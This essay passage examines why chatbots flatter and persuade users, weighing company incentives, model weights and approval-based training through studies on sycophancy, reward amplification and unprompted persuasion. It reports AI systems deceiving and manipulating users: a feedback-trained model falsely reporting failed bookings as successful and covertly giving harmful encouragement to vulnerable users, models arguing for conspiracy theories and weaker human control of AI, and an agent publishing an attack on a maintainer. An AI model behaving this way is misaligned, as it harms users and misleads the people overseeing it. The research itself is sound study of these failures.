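A company that sells subscriptions earns more if a warmer chatbot keeps users subscribed for longer. Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and pays $200. If a warmer manner reduces cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $250. A company that sells advertising gains from longer and more frequent conversations because it can show more ads. Competition adds to the pressure, since users who find one chatbot too blunt can easily try another. Even a company that dislikes flattery therefore has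 a reason to tolerate some of it.

But the same financial incentives also reward usefulness, since a chatbot that reliably fixes code will also keep its subscribers. A company that charges a flat fee may prefer customers who renew every month but write little, because it pays for the computing power used in each reply. The incentive to prolong conversations is stronger where advertising pays for them.

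A motive also doesn't prove that a company acted on it, and only evidence about the company's decisions can show that. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes, as hypotheses for researchers to test, that causes such as misaligned optimisation objectives could lead to traits such as relationships with no natural endpoint, and that these traits could lead to harms such as reduced autonomy.

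Competition could make a pleasing style common even if no company chose it to please users. If ten companies gave their chatbots different manners for unrelated reasons, and users drifted towards the most flattering, only the companies with flattering chatbots would survive. The incentive would then explain why the style is common without showing that anyone had set out to influence people.

### When nobody intended the effect

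Fogg's theory is a problem for people who blame the maker. If persuasion requires intent, and no one intended the chatbot's flattery to change anybody's mind, then the flattery is no more persuasion than the rainstorm is. Fogg himself separates a technology's intended impact from its unintended side effects, though he wants researchers to study both. An unplanned effect isn't a choice, so it seems unfair to treat a company that arrived at a flattering style by accident like one that sought it.

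The best reply is that a company makes a choice when it learns that its chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, could correct this, and leaves the chatbot as it is. Suppose the umbrella manufacturer discovers that smoke from its chimney is causing the rain, notices that sales have risen, and leaves the chimney alone. It never planned the rain, but it has now decided to let it continue. Rubel and colleagues likewise extend their account of responsibility from actions to omissions.

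A company may be negligent even before it finds out about a problem with its chatbot. According to Rubel and colleagues, having access to information means being able to obtain it under reasonable conditions, so a company can be responsible for something it didn't know. If an ordinary test would have shown that the chatbot encourages people to resign without first asking what savings they have, the company can't excuse itself by saying it never ran one.

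A company can keep an effect without intending it. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he did not intend to destroy the car, but few people would excuse him from paying for it. A company might similarly keep a chatbot's warm manner because it comforts frightened users, and accept some flattery as a side effect. That could be reasonable, but it is the company's decision, and users can fairly ask for the reasons. The case for holding the company responsible is weaker when its engineers know about an effect but can't remove it without causing something worse, such as a chatbot that contradicts people for the sake of it.

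### Models that run without the company

Open-weight models are a harder case for this view, because experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models can change people's minds without a company's product around them. If "the product" means only what a company builds around the weights, it can't be the source of all the influence.

The influence may still belong to the maker, whose post-training gave the model its manner. Someone who downloads the model then adds their own intent. They may want to persuade other people, for example by using it to write to voters, or to change themselves by using it as a coach.

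Rehak argues that publishing a model does little to spread control of the technology. Building a large one requires data from around the world, human labour to refine it, and regular updates, which only wealthy organisations can afford. He has a point about who can build such models, but others can alter a published one, as Maiya and colleagues did.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens an argument made by both Rehak and Rubel and colleagues, that companies show their control over a system when they fix its faults. OpenAI could withdraw an update from ChatGPT, but a developer can't recall published weights from other people's computers. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore responsible mainly for the manner it trained into the model and for the decision to publish. Anyone who trains a copy further is responsible for what they change.

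### Choosing a direction without foreseeing the result

A developer can reward encouragement in training and still be surprised by the results. Andreas Matthias made a more general version of this objection in a 2004 article that Rubel and colleagues discuss. He argued that a learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, so nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. He called this a responsibility gap. One of his examples is a toy that is still learning its way around a new home when it injures a child.

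Rubel and colleagues reply that Matthias looks only at what the toy did. They imagine a manufacturer that developed, marketed and sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and they hold the manufacturer responsible for those actions. They leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist. But they would call it agency laundering if this manufacturer claimed in its defence that the learning process was too opaque for anyone to anticipate the injury.

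Matthias's argument also fits chatbots less well than it fits the toy, because a chatbot's weights don't change while people talk to it. Before release, the developer can test the same weights that users will use. It could send the tired woman's message a thousand times and count how many replies encourage her to resign and how many mention money. It couldn't predict which reply she will get, but it would have a good estimate of how likely she is to get a reckless one.

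Long conversations are harder to test because no developer can try every combination of messages and memories. In early 2025, OpenAI could hardly have predicted that people would post manifestos on behalf of "awakened" ChatGPT personas, as Lopez later described. It had much more reason to check whether an update made GPT-4o flatter people, because a few short conversations could reveal that. OpenAI is therefore less responsible for the first manifestos than for the flattery, but its responsibility for the manifestos grew once it noticed the pattern or should have noticed it.

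## The view that persuasive style is a by-product of training on approval

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that the company had not intended the flattery. On the third view, such flattery starts with the people who compare replies during post-training. For example, a rater might compare two replies to the tired woman who wants to resign, one encouraging her to trust herself and the other with a question about how long her savings would last. The rater may pick the encouraging reply because it is kinder, and will never learn whether she found another job. Training a chatbot with a reward model based on thousands of such choices can make it flattering even though nobody asked for flattery.

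### What raters reward

The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta shifted their answers towards what users wanted to hear. The assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

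The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choice. No feature made more than about six percentage points' difference to the chance that they preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

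A reward model can learn the same preferences. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The model's apparent preference for agreement may therefore be partly a preference for fuller answers.

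Using this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but other kinds became rarer when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. The study therefore supports approval as a plausible cause but doesn't show that it was the main one.

### How a small preference grows

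Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of this process. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is post-training with a reward model. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible reply to a message. Training seeks a high reward without moving too far from the base policy, the one the model had at the start. The policy that best balances these two aims is

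trained policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where y is a reply, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose at first 40% of the model's replies to the tired woman agree that she should resign and 60% raise doubts, and that agreeing replies receive 0.5 more reward. The formula then multiplies the weight of agreement relative to doubt by exp(0.5β). At β = 2, this factor is about 2.72. The weights become 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for agreement and 0.6 for doubt, so agreement rises to 1.09 ÷ 1.69, or about 64%. At β = 4, the factor is about 7.39, and agreement reaches about 83%.

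The rate at which agreement grows with β is the covariance of agreement and reward, or how much the two vary together. When each reply either agrees or doesn't, this equals the share that agree, times the share that don't, times the difference in their average reward. At the start, the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points per unit of β. At 83% agreement, it is only about 7 points because few doubting replies remain. If doubting replies received the extra 0.5 instead, agreement would fall to about 20% at β = 2.

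Training of this kind amplifies tendencies the model already has. If 1% of replies had agreed at the start, the same difference in reward would raise agreement to only 7% at β = 4.

Strong training can also increase agreement even when agreeing replies earn less on average than doubting ones. Suppose every doubting reply earns 1, while 90% of agreeing replies earn 0.5 and the other 10% earn 3. Agreeing replies then average only 0.75, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. Weak training (β = 0.5) does reduce it slightly, from 40% to 39%, but strong training (β = 2) raises it to 79% because it concentrates on the rare replies that earn 3.

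The difference in reward comes from the raters. Under the formula that developers commonly use to turn comparisons into rewards, a difference of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing reply about 62% of the time. A preference that mild would be hard to notice in any one rater. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies.

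They also tested how often approval, as scored by publicly available reward models, favours agreement over correction. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from larger and larger batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

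Choosing among a model's replies doesn't change its weights. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with Llama, using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies. The same bias can therefore enter through post-training or through a component a company adds around the model.

### When users give the feedback

Developers can also train directly on users' reactions, such as the thumbs-up clicks that contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that had already gone through safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs to do so. It also reported failed flight bookings as successful,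 because users who heard about the error tended to give a bad rating.

The researchers then varied the users in therapy-like conversations, so that only some rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Standard sycophancy tests detected no difference from the original model because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

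Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In one attempt, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

These experiments are good evidence that manipulation can arise without anyone choosing it, since the researchers rewarded only approval. They are weaker evidence that the model does not seek approval. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it often planned to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies. A behavioural test like the one Ward and colleagues proposed would better show whether the model seeks approval, for example by checking whether the encouragement continues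 once a good rating is certain.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common such users are.

### How Meta separated flattery from deserved agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, challenges the idea that people simply teach models to flatter. The researchers note that chatbots are often right to agree, so a study that counts every agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. They therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which the chatbot validates something it should have challenged.

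They measured it with a grader, a language model given instructions and 27 worked examples. The grader first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Finally, fixed rules combine the labels and flag the reply if it should have challenged the claim but didn't.

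If the tired woman writes that her manager shouted at her, the grader should treat the claim as plausible but unverifiable, and sympathy is fine. If she adds that employers never mind a long gap between jobs, the grader should flag a reply that accepts the claim and drafts the resignation letter, even if the reply never says she is right.

The grader agreed with the majority of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 replies, and with labels that experts had agreed on for 92 of another 99. In all 24 disagreements on the larger set, the grader flagged a reply that the human majority had passed. Its absolute rates are therefore probably somewhat high, but comparisons between conditions are more reliable.

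### What the preference data contained

The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human choices. Each gap is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column counts only inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
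|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Most of the apparent preference for agreement disappears when only inappropriate agreement counts. Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, so their result may partly reflect raters who liked agreement with users who were right. The averages also hide large differences. When users made invalid moral claims, for example about their treatment of other people, the gap in agreeability was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so its high figure fits the conjecture about people who rate answers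 to their own questions, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

A small gap in the data may still have a large effect on a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices but did not train a model on them. In 8.8% of HH-RLHF comparisons, the preferred reply showed inappropriate agreement and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 6.4%. If a reward model learned exactly those odds, then by the formula above, inappropriate agreement would rise from 40% to about 70% at β = 4. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because a reward model learns many other things from the same pairs. The researchers add that a model trained on a dataset full of users who are right might still learn that agreement in general earns rewards.

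### Flattery from a written rubric

Developers can also have a language model score replies against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy in their request, but the supportiveness rubric penalised replies that challenged the user and rewarded replies that "validate their views".

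They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on one rubric at a time. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and another suppressed it by favouring its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasised rubrics and 36.93% with the suppressed ones, a difference of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasised rubric than with the suppressed one, and the difference was still growing at the end of training.

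No human rater judged these replies during training, so people's taste for flattery cannot directly explain the difference. It came from the wording of a rubric, a part of post-training that the developer could rewrite. But the researchers had searched for values likely to cause this problem, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can produce flattery, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

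### How a user profile increases agreement

The last part of the study tested personalisation in fourteen models from five companies. The models answered 3,298 messages, each written by another model in the voice of an invented person to tempt a chatbot into agreeing. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to about 29%. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

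Past conversations had a smaller effect. Without a profile, a long history of personal conversation raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the history was another person's. A history of similar length about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. When this technical history came between the matching profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points above the baseline. A company could therefore reduce the effect without retraining the model, by changing when and where its product inserts a profile.

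A profile is part of the product layer, but its effect depended heavily on the model's weights. It added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The user's words mattered too. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% when the message showed the user was not very open to disagreement and 14.0% when it invited criticism. If the tired woman's chatbot has a detailed profile of her and she writes that her mind is made up, the product, the weights and her own words may all push the reply towards agreement.

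These profiles described invented people with unusually clear preferences, whereas real memories are usually patchier. Each model wrote only one reply, so the study could not show how agreement builds up during a conversation. One of the graders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored its own answers as well as those of the other models.

### What remains of the simple story

The Meta study found that people's preference for inappropriate agreement was slight on average and varied with who was judging and what they were judging. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from people because people like it. The study doesn't show that personalisation is a bigger cause than human preferences, although 6.97 is much larger than 2.3. The 2.3 figure describes choices between existing replies, while the 6.97 figure describes how models behaved in a test designed to elicit inappropriate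 agreement. Most of the inappropriate agreement in that test was also present before the researchers added a profile.

Meta, the authors' employer, has an interest in the answer because it develops chatbots, and a finding that human feedback is mostly harmless would suit any company that relies on it. Three of the authors also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. But the finding about profiles is inconvenient for a company that personalises its products, and the researchers have published their code, so others can check the work.

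In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears, using three measures of it. After learning only from example conversations, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of training text probably matters more than users' tastes.

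The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. The models with only pre-training all shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. After post-training, every version changed its answer more often in response to such objections. Pre-training thus seems to make models defer to a stated view, and post-training seems to make them more likely to back down in conversation.

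Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the preferences are not human. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the sycophancy of OLMo 3, an open model, to training on pairs of replies in which the preferred and rejected replies came from different models. Training on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase, so the rest apparently came from the contrast between the two sets. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 was the only model in their study to become more sycophantic on all three measures during preference training.

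The third position therefore needs to include causes other than training on human approval, since flattery can also be a by-product of example conversations, a rubric or another model's habits.

### Is choosing the signal the same as choosing the product?

Critics can accept all of this and reply that a company chooses the training signal. It decides who rates replies, what instructions raters get, whether thumbs-up clicks count and how strongly to train. The difference between 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment suggests that these decisions matter. They also involve money. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback costs a company nothing and that training for satisfaction can increase use of its platform. Yang and colleagues write that developers tend to gain from the engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risk.

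A company can also correct the reward signal. In the example of the tired woman, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 40%, however strong the training. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of exactly the right size changes the trained policy less than any other way of stopping agreement from growing.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from the internal activity of an open reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one. Using the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 replies made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, and adding the penalty reduced that dependence. A developer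 who knows about this work and leaves the reward uncorrected has chosen to do so.

Defenders of the third position can answer that developers who choose a training signal do not choose all of its effects. A team that asks for a rubric on supportiveness, for example, has not asked for flattery. Corrections can also go wrong, as when the booking assistant replaced lies with discouragement. Penalising agreement with false claims requires a reliable way to recognise it, which is difficult because agreement is often only implied and the developer may not know which claims are false. Shapira and colleagues also leave open how much of the benefit of ordinary training would remain after the correction in practice.

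The company therefore controls the signal even when it doesn't intend the effects. A company might keep a signal it knows produces flattery for the revenue, or because every available correction made the chatbot less useful. Only the company's own tests and decisions can show which reason applies.

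## Do models persuade when nobody has asked them to?

Training on approval can make a chatbot flatter people, but it can flatter them without trying to change their minds. Most research on persuasion doesn't show whether chatbots try to persuade people in ordinary use, because researchers usually instruct the model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Such experiments measure the model's ability to persuade, not its inclination to.

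The difference can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose chatbot A argues for something in 2% of ordinary conversations and moves people by 10 percentage points when it does, while chatbot B argues in half of its conversations and moves people by 3 points. If neither has any effect when it isn't arguing, A's average effect is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per conversation and B's is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In an experiment where researchers told both to persuade, A would look far more influential.

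Whether models persuade unprompted also matters to the three positions. If they argue only when told to, the influence comes mostly from whoever wrote the instruction, usually the company that deploys the model. If they argue without being told to, at least part of the influence comes from the weights and would be present in any product that uses the model. That would support both the view that the model is an influence in its own right and the view that its style is an accident of training.

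### Persuasive techniques in everyday replies

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations that don't call for it. They turned 40 Reddit posts, from forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, into opening questions. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. One of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered. In half of the 6,000 conversations, they told the answering model to convince the user that its answer was correct. In the other half, they asked it only for the next reply an AI would make.

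Another model then labelled each reply with up to three persuasion techniques from a list of 40. Without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal.

The first of these figures is less alarming than it looks, because the list is so broad that it is hard to write a helpful reply that uses nothing on it. The labelling model received worked examples about giving up smoking. In one, explaining how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal. In another, telling someone that a new attempt is a sign of strength counts as encouragement, and asking why they want to quit now counts as "reflective thinking".

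A chatbot could tell the tired woman who wants to resign "Trust yourself", which is encouragement, or "Work out how many months your savings would last, because finding a job can take a while", which is a logical appeal. Both replies count as persuasion, although the first hurries her towards resigning and the second slows her down. Counting techniques can't distinguish a chatbot that steers people from one that explains things.

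The labels are also unreliable. On a small sample that two people had labelled by hand, only 58.3% of the techniques the labelling model named were ones that either person had found. The researchers used a different setting of this model for the Reddit comments, where its accuracy score was 73.3, compared with 98.1 for the chatbots' replies. Some of the gap between chatbots and people may come from the labelling. Reddit comments can also be very short, which leaves less room for any technique.

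The study involved no real users, so it couldn't measure changes in belief, and Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people, supports that warning. The researchers scored the conversations using several existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language, and almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.

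The comparisons within *Spontaneous Persuasion* are more informative than its totals. The five models favoured different techniques when given the same questions with no product around them. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11.1 points more often than the average, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often. The simulated user's style made much less difference. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that persuasive habits come from training choices and are not inevitable in language models. The study doesn't show which choices are responsible, but it does show that the differences are in the models' weights.

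Encouragement also varied by topic, appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health compared with 19.6% overall. A person in distress may well need encouragement, but the researchers worry that so much of it could validate harmful beliefs or put people off seeking professional help.

When models were instructed to persuade, framing (presenting facts in a favourable light) became 18.4 percentage points more common. Reflective thinking (inviting people to think for themselves) fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. Results obtained under that instruction may therefore not apply to the same models in ordinary conversation.

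### How harmless training can produce harmful arguments

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful test because it defines a persuasion attempt more narrowly, counting a reply only if it argued for a particular claim. The researchers took an existing set of 600 claims, from harmless facts to incitements to violence, and removed the instruction to persuade that normally goes with them. For each claim, a simulated user told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that they didn't believe it. A second model then judged whether the reply was an attempt to change the user's mind.

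Even before any changes, this model tried to persuade the doubting user of harmless facts 91% of the time and of conspiracy theories 23% of the time. The 91% is mostly good, because someone who is wrong about a fact needs to be told, and a chatbot that never argued unless asked would be sycophantic. The 23% is worrying because the user had given the model no reason to defend a conspiracy theory.

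Chang and colleagues then tried to make the model more argumentative in two ways. One was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. They extracted patterns for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and a fourth from examples of persuasion. The steered models showed the intended traits but did not reliably argue more. With the hallucinating persona, for instance, attempts to persuade on conspiracy claims rose by four points, while attempts on several other kinds of claim fell slightly.

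The other way was fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. The researchers used a published collection of short arguments on 56 uncontroversial claims and left out the 280 deliberately deceptive ones. After training on the remaining arguments, about 1,000 harmless ones, the model behaved as follows.

| Kind of claim | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
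| Harmless fact | 91% | Above 91% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

When a user said that they saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original model agreed that both had their merits, while the fine-tuned model insisted that fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". The fine-tuned model also argued with a user who said it was wrong to kidnap and torture somebody's relative, replying that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary. Nothing in its new training data had recommended violence, but it had apparently learned to take a side, which sometimes meant defending terrible claims.

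A third experiment used training data full of malicious replies, and attempts to persuade people of plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 82%. Few reputable companies would train a chatbot on such data. But a company might easily train a shopping assistant on good sales arguments, and the experiment with harmless arguments suggests that the assistant could then defend conspiracy theories. This strongly supports the view that persuasive habits can be a by-product of training. It also gives companies a reason to test for these habits, since the developer chooses the training data and can measure the result before release.

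After training, the habit of arguing is in the model's weights and appears without any instruction. This supports the view that persuasive power comes from the language model. But the experiment provides no evidence that the model had the goal of making people believe in conspiracies, because a habit of arguing would produce the same figures.

The result still depends on one small model, one collection of arguments and a judge whose decisions no human checked. The test also ignored arguments against a claim, so the almost unchanged figure for controversial claims could hide a large increase in how much the fine-tuned model argued against them. The rise from 0% to 4% is only a handful of replies. The 36-point rise for conspiracy theories is much harder to dismiss, but it might not be as large in a commercial model with far more safety training.

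### A writing assistant with an opinion

Neither of these studies involved people whose minds could change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Its suggestions favoured social media for half of these people and opposed it for the other half.

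The assistant only made one opinion easier to write down, without addressing the participants or arguing with them. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in their posts that social media is good as the control group, who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

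Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced when it took their side, and 30% did when it took the opposite side. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion" and doubt that new information explains all of it. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas good arguments would have persuaded them gradually. One possible explanation is that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

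The study shows that a model can change minds without being told to persuade anyone, but the researchers supplied the opinion. Their hidden prompt asked GPT-3 to explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. When the prompt appeared only at the beginning of the text, GPT-3 went along with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a reminder just before the latest sentence. The model's default was therefore to agree with its user, and the direction of its influence came from text that a company could quickly add or remove. This supports the product explanation better than the model explanation.

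### Voters who talked to a chatbot about the candidates

A stronger test would not give the model an opinion to express. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Hidden Persuaders*, a study run while Joe Biden was still a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 935 registered voters to divide 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump. Of these, 695 then had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers prompted the model to discuss the candidates' policies, without telling it to persuade anyone. The other 240 voters wrote their own thoughts on political questions.

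All three models leaned towards Biden in conversation, even with Trump supporters. After adjusting for starting positions, voters who had talked to a model gave Biden between 1.5 and 2.3 points more than the control group did. Trump supporters and undecided voters accounted for the change. Biden supporters already gave him 93 points on average, so their ratings could not rise much.

The paper gives more prominence to a larger number, the growth of Biden's lead among participants from 0.7% to 4.6%. That figure counts each person as a whole vote for whichever candidate they favoured, however slightly, so an undecided voter who moved from 50 points to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. The average shift of about two points better reflects how much people changed their minds, although a small shift among undecided voters could matter in a close election.

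This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a model can move people in a direction nobody specified. The lean also seems to have grown in post-training. The researchers had three open-weight models vote 100 times each, with and without post-training. Mixtral chose Biden 47 times before post-training and 100 after, Llama 3 went from 85 to 100, and Qwen 1.5 chose him every time in both versions. Potter and colleagues could not identify which part of post-training was responsible, and there is no sign that the developers intended it. Under both the first and third positions, we would expect to find an apparently unintended lean like this, stored in the weights and able to move voters.

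It's less clear that the lean caused the shift. Among undecided voters, replies that favoured Biden more strongly were associated with larger shifts. But GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect even though it leaned towards him least of the three models. Some of Trump's supporters became more loyal after hearing what they considered propaganda, while others moved away from him because the chatbot had seemed fair. The control group did not talk to a neutral chatbot, so some of the effect could come simply from learning about the policies. The researchers tried only one prompt, and they measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the shift may have faded before anyone voted.

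*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on particular issues. Voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The paper also compares 43 models with legislators, judges and ordinary voters, and finds that models look moderate overall because their strong views on different subjects cancel out. A model could therefore push the same person left on one issue and right on another, and a company that tested only the model's average lean would miss both effects. The experiment is evidence of unprompted persuasion only to the extent that the models were free to choose whether to argue.

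### One model under opposite instructions

The study by Shen and colleagues is a poor example of influence without an instruction to persuade, though Poungpeth and colleagues cite it as another. People in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. For about two-thirds of them, the researchers had told the model to secretly guide the user towards a particular aim. Some aims were harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent on the chatbot or steering them towards sponsored products. Others were benign, such as encouraging them to seek support from friends.

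Beliefs moved an average of 5.83 points towards the hidden aim, compared with 1.44 points in the control group. Almost all of the movement came from conversations with harmful aims, where beliefs moved around 10 points. The researchers suggest that people already agreed with many of the benign aims and so had less room to change. The median shift in the control group was zero, but this doesn't show how GPT-4o behaves by default, because the researchers had told it to give balanced advice and not to push the user towards any decision.

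The study does show how much a product's standing instructions can matter. The model's weights were the same in every conversation, but GPT-4o moved people about 10 points towards beliefs that served somebody else under one set of instructions and barely moved them under another. A company that can switch the effect on and off by changing the instructions can't plausibly attribute the influence to the model alone.

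An experiment could separate the two causes by adding a third group, whose chatbot had no instruction about persuasion either way. For example, people who are thinking of leaving their jobs could rate the statement "I should resign now" before and after the chat. Suppose their ratings move 10 points towards agreement when the chatbot is told to encourage resignation, and 1 point when it is told to stay neutral. If the third group moves 8 points, most of the effect comes from the model's weights. If it moves 2 points, the instruction matters much more. The result could easily differ between models, since the five in *Spontaneous Persuasion* differed so much in style.

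### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The same question arises with autonomous agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as writing code or publishing a web page, without a person approving each one. In 2026 one of these agents published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. The attack alone can't establish that the model set out to influence people unasked, because an agent also works from instructions written by its operator, the person who sets it up and runs it.

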